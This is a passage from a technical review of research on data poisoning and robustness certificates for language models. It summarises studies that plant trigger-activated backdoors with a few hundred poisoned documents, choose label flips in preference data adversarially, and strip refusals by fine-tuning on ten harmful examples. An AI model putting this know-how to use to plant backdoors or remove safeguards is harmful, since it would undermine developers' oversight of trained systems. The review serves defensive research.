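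Standard errors don't reveal this kind of fragility. Suppose the standard error is σ/√N, where N is the number of data points and σ is the noise in the estimate. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, dropping the worst 1% of the points moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, whatever the sample size. An effect of 0.025σ is 2.5 standard errors from zero with 10,000 points and 25 with a million, yet dropping the worst 1% reverses it in both cases. This can happen even when the data contain no outliers or errors.

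Small data changes can also flip results in biology. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, compared gene activity in healthy and diseased gut cells. Removing one cell out of more than 1,000 changed hundreds of results for individual genes. Summarizing across genes gave limited protection, since dropping less than 2% of the cells could change at least half of the ten most prominent gene groups.

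### Fragile results that the search misses

The shortcut can also miss a small set of data whose removal would reverse the result. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested it on linear regressions in which dropping at most 1% of the data reverses the slope. They found three arrangements of data in which the shortcut fails to find such a set.

In the simplest example, 1,000 points follow a line with a slope of −1, and one outlier sits at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1, and removing it brings the slope back to nearly −1. But the method drops a different point because the outlier's influence score is tiny. The score is tiny because the fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier and would still do so if the outlier counted slightly less. The slope moves back toward −1 only when the outlier's weight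 is close to zero. Behavior B in the earlier example poses the same difficulty, since its initial slope did not predict its collapse.

The second arrangement has ten outliers close together. The slope is 0.52 with them and −0.99 without them, but removing only one barely changes it because the other nine remain. Each outlier therefore looks unimportant on its own, which statisticians call masking. Calculating the exact effect of removing each one does not help, because the ten effects do not add up to the effect of removing all ten. Masking is probably common in the training data of language models, where many examples teach nearly the same thing.

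In the third arrangement, most of the points have almost the same x value, so they barely determine a slope on their own. Removing the ten points that lie elsewhere changes the slope from 7.40 to −1.04.

Methods that add up the separate effects of data points also failed on real data. In a data set of 65,539 mouse brain cells, they missed 172 cells (0.26%) that determined whether the link between two genes was positive or negative. In a thinned set of 340 house sales, they missed three houses that determined the sign of the link between pool area and price.

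A greedy search did better. It calculates the exact effect of removing each point, drops the most influential one, refits the regression and repeats. It passed every test, although researchers have built artificial data sets that defeat it. On 75,000 data points with 50 variables, it took about 75 seconds, while adding up effects took less than a tenth of a second. That speed depends on a linear regression shortcut that gives the exact effect of each removal without a separate refit. For a language model, finding those effects would take one training run per training example, and the search would have to repeat all those runs after each removal.

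### How many examples support one prediction

A similar search can test a single output of a model. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a classifier's decision about one test text. They used logistic regression on five tasks, including judging movie reviews, grading essays and detecting hate speech. Their method finds a first set by adding up influence scores. It then updates the model as if that set had been removed, recalculates the scores and searches within the set for a smaller one.

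With word counts as input, the method found such a set for 78% of the movie reviews but only 12% of the essays. The sets for movie reviews contained 151 training reviews on average. Retraining confirmed nearly all the flips for movie reviews but fewer elsewhere. For tweets represented by features from BERT, an early language model, the method proposed a set for 90% of the test cases, and retraining flipped the prediction in 68%.

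In one case, the classifier wrongly labeled a favorable review that mentioned sex and drugs as negative. Removing one negative training review that also mentioned them corrected the mistake. Some confident predictions also depended on small sets of training examples, so a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to how robust its answer is.

Relabeling training examples can be more damaging than deleting them, because it takes support away from one answer and gives it to the other. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction in the simple two-way classifiers they studied.

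For neural networks, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, call the smallest such set for removal the data support of a prediction. They estimate it without influence functions. They train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a simple formula to the results:

predicted output = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the training examples i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is example i's estimated contribution to one particular output, and b is a constant. Adding up the largest weights until the prediction flips gives an estimate of the data support. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the formula closely predicted the average output of 100 networks trained on each new subset. Because the weights come from actual training runs, they do not depend on a slope calculated at one finished model. The drawback is that the method requires many training runs. The formula is also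 fitted to random subsets, so predicting the effect of a hand-picked removal is an extrapolation, and researchers still have to retrain to check it.

### Guarantees from voting

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) provides certificates by changing how the system is trained. A developer divides the training data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each corrupted example then affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

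Suppose that 50 models vote 35 to 15 for refusing a request. Each corrupted example can move one vote from the winner to the loser, which narrows the gap of 20 by two. After nine corrupted examples, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the system still refuses. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, k corrupted examples cannot change the outcome if

winner's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2k + 1

This guarantee holds for any corrupted examples because it assumes that a single one gives an attacker full control of the model trained on its shard. Real attacks are usually weaker, so the system's actual breakdown point is probably higher than the certified one. But the guarantee applies only to the voting system's result on the input the models voted on. It doesn't measure how fragile one model trained on all 50 shards would be.

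### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify than a yes-or-no decision, because changing one word affects every word after it and many different wordings are equally acceptable. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. A stability certificate guarantees that a given number of corrupted training examples cannot change the output at all, while a validity certificate guarantees only that they cannot produce a specified harmful output.

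Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and "Sorry" gets 46 votes, "Unfortunately" 44 and "Sure" 10. One corrupted example could tie the first two, so the word has no stability certificate. The validity certificate covers 23 corrupted examples, because that many could raise "Sure" to only 33 votes, leaving one of the others with at least 34. A 24th could let "Sure" win 34 to 33 to 33. For refusals, validity is usually the more useful guarantee, since a developer cares more about whether the model complies than about how it phrases a refusal.

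For longer outputs, the models vote on each token in turn, and the weakest certificate for any token applies to the whole passage. Voting on entire phrases is faster, but it splits the votes among slightly different wordings, which shrinks the margins.

The largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided them into 500 shards of 100 examples and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion weights on each. The median certified radius across test cases was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The maximum possible with 500 models is 250, so this result reflects the number of shards more than any property of the behavior. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in sequence on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running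 them in parallel would avoid most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but lowered the median radius to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

Certificates for preference training were much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards, which limits the basic stability certificate to nine changed pairs even when the models all agree. For OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the basic methods gave these results:

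| Changed pairs | First token certified stable | Average certified stable length | First token certified valid | Average certified valid length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 tokens | 100% | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 tokens | 99.1% | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 tokens | 54.8% | 9.2 tokens |

Certifying many prompts together gives stronger results. Nine corrupted pairs that break the answer to one prompt may not break the answer to another, because the deciding votes come from different models. For batches of 100 prompts, Ghitu and Wicker certified that in at least 92% of cases, nine changed pairs could not induce the harmful first token. This held for all three models tested. The result comes closest to a certificate for a behavior rate, since it limits how many answers the same corrupted data can change.

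Voting also helped against an attack far beyond what the certificates cover. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to insert a target such as Tesla into the models' answers. For OLMo-1B, its success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to 5.7% with 20 models voting. All these certificates cover only changes to the fine-tuning data. Every copy starts from the same base model, so voting offers no guarantee if the pretraining data is corrupt.

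### Random and adversarial label flips

The effect of random errors in preference data has a simple formula. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and that each label is swapped with probability η. The data then favors A with probability

P′ = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = P + η(1 − 2P)

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) learns exactly this distorted probability. DPO is a common method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The distortion moves P toward one half by 2η times its distance from one half. If P is 0.9 and η is 0.1, it moves by 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, to 0.82.

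| True preference P | Learned at η = 0.1 | Learned at η = 0.3 | Learned at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Randomly flipping labels shifts the strongest preferences most, but no preference reverses until half the labels are wrong, so the breakdown point for reversal is one half. The random label swaps in *Aligning to Illusions* followed this pattern. A developer who needs a model to refuse almost every time would set a stricter threshold, and flipping 10% of labels at random could already exceed it.

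Label errors can harm real training more than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes unlimited data and a model that fits that data perfectly. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's current preference, and these include many of the mislabeled ones. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found error rates of 20 to 40% in preference data, and one in which a 10-percentage-point increase in noise reduced DPO's performance by as much as 30%.

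An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than the same number of random flips. In a set of 150,000 preference pairs, for example, only 500 might concern a particular kind of request. Swapping 10% of all labels at random would change about 50 of those 500 and leave the overall preference unchanged. An adversary could reverse it by swapping 251 of them, which is less than 0.2% of the data. The attack would require more flips if the model also learned the behavior from related pairs.

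*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes attacks that swap the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs. It uses a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and let β be a constant that controls how closely training stays to the original model. Swapping the two answers shifts that pair's gradient by βv, whatever the current weights are, so each flip's effect on the gradient is known before training starts. If 90 pairs have a v of length 0.1 and 10 have a v of length 1, all in the same direction, flipping ten pairs at random shifts the total gradient by 1.9β on average, while flipping the ten with the largest v shifts it by 10β.

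The same calculation can be used to defend against an attack, by removing the pairs with the largest potential impact before training. Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 preference pairs from Stanford, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, removing them cut the KL divergence between the attacked model and the clean one, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that steered the model toward a chosen target, the defense did only about 9% better than a comparison that also penalized large changes to the weights. Removing pairs also discards good data, which could do more harm than the attack when fewer labels are flipped. The theory does not extend to full language models, whose features change during training.

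### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that some tasks tolerate more corrupted data than others because they require less clean data. If even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no defense can tolerate more than about N/n corrupted examples in a training set of N. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so it gives only an order of magnitude. For 100,000 training examples, the limit would be on the order of 1,000 corrupted examples if the task needs 100 clean ones, and on the order of 10 if it needs 10,000.

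If one example in n is corrupt, a random sample of n examples contains one corrupt example on average. For large n, about 63% of such samples contain at least one, so a learner that needs n examples will often learn from some bad data. Partition-and-vote comes close to this limit by dividing N examples into shards of n. This gives N/n models, each with just enough data to learn the task, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of them. If the conjecture is true, no other defense can do better by more than a constant factor, and the way to improve robustness is to find methods that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness of a classifier of small photographs, and tripled that of a traffic sign classifier, just by training on altered copies of the images to make learning more efficient.

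They proved the conjecture for a few simple problems. In one, a learner has to memorize unrelated facts. If a million training sentences cover 10,000 facts equally, each fact appears in about 100 sentences. An attacker who rewrites those 100 controls what the model learns about the fact, because the other 999,900 sentences contain no information about it. In another problem, the learner can already separate the inputs into groups and only has to learn each group's label, so the clean data required grows with the number of groups. This is a rough analogy for fine-tuning a pretrained model that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. With only two groups, the task needs few examples and should be comparatively easy to defend.

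Nobody has proved the conjecture for language models. It describes the best possible defense, so ordinary fine-tuning could fail with much less bad data, just as it takes fewer bad values to distort a mean than a median.

The conjecture also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it can overstate the danger to a model's overall performance, because changing different answers may require different corrupted examples, and there may be no single set that changes them all. A behavior rate covers many prompts, so it could be harder to change than the individual answers. How much harder depends on how far the effect of a corrupted example spreads to other prompts.

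## Poisoning experiments and how much data they need

Researchers can also look for a breakdown point directly by adding poisoned examples to the training data until a chosen behavior appears. A poisoned example is one that someone has added or altered to change the model's behavior. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Backdoors are convenient to study because researchers can test the same model with and without the trigger.

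For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents has predicted success much better than their share of the training data. The difference is large for big models. Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. If only the number matters, a few hundred documents might be enough, however large the training set is. But the number needed varies widely between behaviors and training methods, and in some experiments a fixed amount of poison became more effective when researchers added clean data.

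### A near-constant count in pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

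The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The number of documents needed to plant this behavior with this kind of poison is therefore between 100 and 250.

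The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard data set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell more than twentyfold with no clear loss of effect. Model size and the amount of clean data grew together, so their effects could have cancelled out. However, the results were also similar when the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half or double the usual data, a fourfold range of clean text at each model size.

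In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But the attack required more of them when a larger share of each batch (the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights) was poisoned. The researchers suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments that include poisoned examples. If so, the number of poisoned examples matters partly because it tracks the number of those adjustments.

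Both behaviors are low-stakes, and Souly and colleagues chose them because they can be measured during pretraining. A base model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that removes refusals could be measured only after safety training. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that so little data could plant a dangerous behavior in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

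The German backdoor was also easy to weaken. Further pretraining on clean text reduced it slowly, and fine-tuning aimed directly at it worked much faster. In a version of the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fine-tuning on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on Pythia brought the rate close to zero.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

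Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in whether the attack worked. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one example in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused. The larger sets added ordinary instruction data, so the experiment did not test what happens when these refusals become scarce.

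The results on GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar. For the switch to German, success rates passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the required k by only about 17%. The formula gives about 32 and 37 examples for these two sizes, fewer than were needed in the actual runs, so it is better for comparing sizes than for predicting k. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

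The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 90 to 20. A developer could therefore change how many poisoned examples an attack needs without changing the data.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-weight model a hidden, unauthorized action. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

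None of this contradicts the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns the best possible defense, because these models had none.

### Biased comments before and after instruction tuning

A planted preference, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied biased text of the kind people can post in public comments on web pages. Using simulated comments, they estimated that about 0.13% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive, could carry such text through the usual filters into a training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining collection.

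To see whether this text would affect a model, they pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included short passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Base models trained on clean data did so 52 to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added over a clean model of the same size.

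| Weights | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest share of poisoned data, the effect on the largest model was almost four times the effect on the smallest. But the largest model also saw more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so a share of 0.001% is about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The result therefore does not show that larger models are more susceptible.

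Most of the difference disappears when the models compared saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65-million model at 0.1% and the 709-million model at 0.01% each saw nearly 3 million, and their preferences moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. At a tenth of those doses, the same two models moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match was less close between the 150-million model at 0.01% and the 1.3-billion model at 0.001%, which saw 600,000 and 520,000 poisoned tokens but moved by 16.0 and 11.2 points. Each run also drew its poison from only 40 short texts, so a higher dose repeated the same texts more often.

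Instruction tuning, a round of supervised fine-tuning on clean data, removed much of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. The remaining shifts in the larger models are only a few points and do not rise steadily with the dose, so they are hard to tell apart from noise. A breakdown point measured just after pretraining could therefore greatly overstate how fragile the finished model is.

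### Why results on model size differ

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that larger models were generally more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, another to express bias against Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

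The researchers scored each behavior from 0 to 1. After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in learned harmfulness and 0.09 in learned bias. Insecure code showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. In one family, Gemma-2, larger models instead appeared to learn less from the poison.

These findings need not conflict with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, so the amount and share of poison were the same at every size. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest much the same explanation as this one: if larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and the extra clean text slightly weakens the poison, the two effects could roughly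 cancel. The studies also measured different outcomes. Bowen and colleagues measured how much of a behavior the models had learned at low doses, whereas a test of whether a backdoor passes a threshold can miss differences in how quickly models learn.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied model size while holding the amount of pretraining data fixed. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data. The planted behavior was a harmful action by an AI agent, and a test prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. With one kind of trigger, the success rate rose with model size from 13% to 52% to 93%. With another, it rose from 2% to 4% to 10.5%. At the same dose of poison, the largest model's success rate was therefore about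 nine times higher with the first trigger than with the second.

Lower doses had far less effect. In single runs of the largest model with the weaker trigger, the success rate fell from 20% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest dose contained 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, so that number doesn't carry over to every behavior. The experiment also shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training.

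Hu and colleagues found that more of the planted behavior survived in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that less survived. One possible reason is that a preference between two companies can affect the ordinary answers that instruction tuning changes, while a backdoor stays inactive during clean training. The studies also used different models, doses and tests, and neither isolates the cause.

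### When clean data strengthens the poison

In experiments by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), reported in *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean data made a fixed set of poisoned examples far more effective. One would expect clean data, if it had any effect, to dilute the poison instead. The paper cites an earlier study that fits this expectation, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a general backdoor.

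Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that does not mention it. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned another copy on these lists and asked it ordinary questions in English.

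After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the model answered 72% of questions that mentioned Michael in German, but not questions that mentioned other names. Longer training cannot explain the change, because the model still gave no German answers after training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps. Even with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

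The researchers also varied the poisoned share of a training set fixed at 30,000 examples. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of them were. The exact peak is uncertain because, in a second set of runs, the average rate at 30% poisoned was 36.7% and the highest average came at 35%.

The same effect appeared outside subliminal learning, in an experiment where the poison was 600 examples that named birds by archaic 19th-century names. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger. An AI judge scored the answers, and it was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from related runs that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. This leniency is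 unlikely to explain such a large increase.

In a simpler test, the researchers poisoned a small image classifier's training data with images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. They then tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned. It labeled 9.8% of these images as 7 when trained without additional clean data, and 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered more than the amount.

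The poisoning worked best when the clean data resembled the poisoned data but lacked both the trigger and the trait. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data gave a rate of 0%. The trigger was also necessary. Removing the names from all the examples brought the rate to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

### A two-feature explanation

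Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The model has two features. One represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger. Let w₁ and w₂ be their coefficients, and let the trait be 1 in the poisoned examples and 0 in the clean ones. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of the same task, training minimizes

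n_p(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + n_c w₁² + a w₁² + c w₂²

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data only requires w₁ + w₂ to be close to 1. The penalties a and c determine how that total is split. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a, because the trigger is only a name, while the task affects the whole prompt and answer. Linking the trait mostly to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty, which leaves w₂ small. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model shows the trait only weakly, with strength w₂.

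Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes w₁ toward zero and forces w₂ to account for the poisoned examples. Solving for w₂ gives

w₂ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the constants the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the coefficients are:

| Clean examples | Task coefficient w₁ | Trigger coefficient w₂ |
|---|---|---|
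| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

If the training set starts with no clean data, doubling the poison to 10,000 examples barely changes w₂, while adding 50 clean examples nearly doubles it. For clean data that is less similar to the poison, Clarke and colleagues replace n_c with q n_c, where q ranges from 1 for data from the same task to 0 for unrelated data, which has no effect.

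The formula may also explain why clean data had so little effect on the simple backdoors. When n_c is very large, the last term almost disappears and w₂ is close to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining data contains so much text without the trigger that it may already be in this range. This is an extrapolation, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

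The model matches the general shape of the results better than the details. For a fixed total of 30,000 examples and q = 1, it predicts a peak at about 50% poisoned, while the observed peak was at 30%. It also predicts that training on poisoned examples alone can never teach much of the trait, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, reached an average peak rate of 76% after training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

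The formula also has no sharp threshold for the number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned examples, but its peak rate of German answers averaged 21% with 500 and 78% with 1,500. For the same three amounts of poison, but with unlimited clean data, w₂ in the formula rises smoothly from 0.21 to 0.25 to 0.50.

The minimum of about 500 also depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the trait never appeared when training used batches of 16, 32 or 64. It appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128, and in all three with batches of 256, though it reached only 2% in one of those. The trait began to appear near the batch size at which an average batch contained one poisoned example. For the same reason, too much clean data can weaken the effect of a small number of poisoned examples.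 With batches of 128, the trait peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples, but at 0% and 2% in two runs with 200,000.

### Breakdown points depend on the rest of the data

A breakdown point therefore depends on more than the behavior itself. For German answers after the trigger, 5,000 poisoned number lists were too few when they were the only training data, but more than enough alongside 100,000 clean lists. The model, batch size, learning rate and any later training can also change the breakdown point.

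More poison also doesn't always produce more of the planted behavior, although there is still a breakdown point. Suppose a developer treats a 20% rate of German answers as failure and tests training sets of 30,000 examples. A set with 30% poison fails, but a completely poisoned set passes. A developer who tests a suspicious data set by itself, or only at the largest dose, could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

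Clean data can make a model safer on ordinary prompts while leaving the backdoor intact. In the fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most models that had learned the hidden action also took it without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the action took it on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

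### Damage to general performance

For a model's overall quality, the share of corrupted data may be a more natural measure than the count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's ability to predict clean text. They did not measure backdoors. Their outcome is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

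In the pretraining runs, Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length.

This is surprising because a theory that assumes a smooth loss predicts an exponent of 2. If clean training has reached the lowest point of the loss, a small share ε of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat at its lowest point, so it rises with the square of that movement, and doubling the poison should quadruple the damage.

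Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples can produce other exponents. If these examples carry useful information and training limits each example's influence, a higher limit preserves more of that information but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best limit depends on the amount of poison, and with that limit the damage grows as a fractional power of ε.

They solve this exactly for a simplified linear regression in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The exponent depends on the amount of data per dimension. If that amount is fixed, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If it grows without limit before the poisoned share shrinks toward zero, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. The table shows the results for q = 2, next to the smooth theory.

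| Case | Exponent | Reduction in damage from cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth theory | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Ample data, q = 2 | 1 | 100 times |
| Fixed data per dimension, q = 2 | 0.5 | 10 times |

When each dimension has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can ruin the estimate for that dimension, and a smaller ε only reduces the number of dimensions ruined. With ample data, each dimension has enough clean examples to dilute the effect of the poisoned ones.

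The exponent also determines the initial slope of the damage, which Hampel's influence curve measures. The slope is zero when the exponent is above 1, so a first-order estimate would predict no harm. When the exponent is below 1, the slope is infinite, and the first traces of poison do the most harm per unit.

The link to language models is less certain than the regression result. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit on individual examples, but they have not shown that the assumptions behind this argument hold in real training. They also poisoned a larger share of the data than most backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may fail when the share is very small.

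## Fine-tuning experiments on refusals

Further training on unrelated material can weaken an assistant's refusals. In one set of experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to make models give unsafe answers to most harmful requests. The same examples did far less damage under a gentler training method, and ten examples of refusing were enough to repair it. Refusals are therefore easy to weaken or restore, but it is unclear whether they are more fragile than a model's other abilities, because some of the training that removed refusals also badly damaged those abilities.

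### Harmful and harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested them on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, although developers typically use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no openly toxic content also removed most refusals, so screening the data for harmful text is not a complete defense.

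Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. They used public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning newer models on harmful and harmless data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an answer another model judged unsafe.

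| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| School math problems | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

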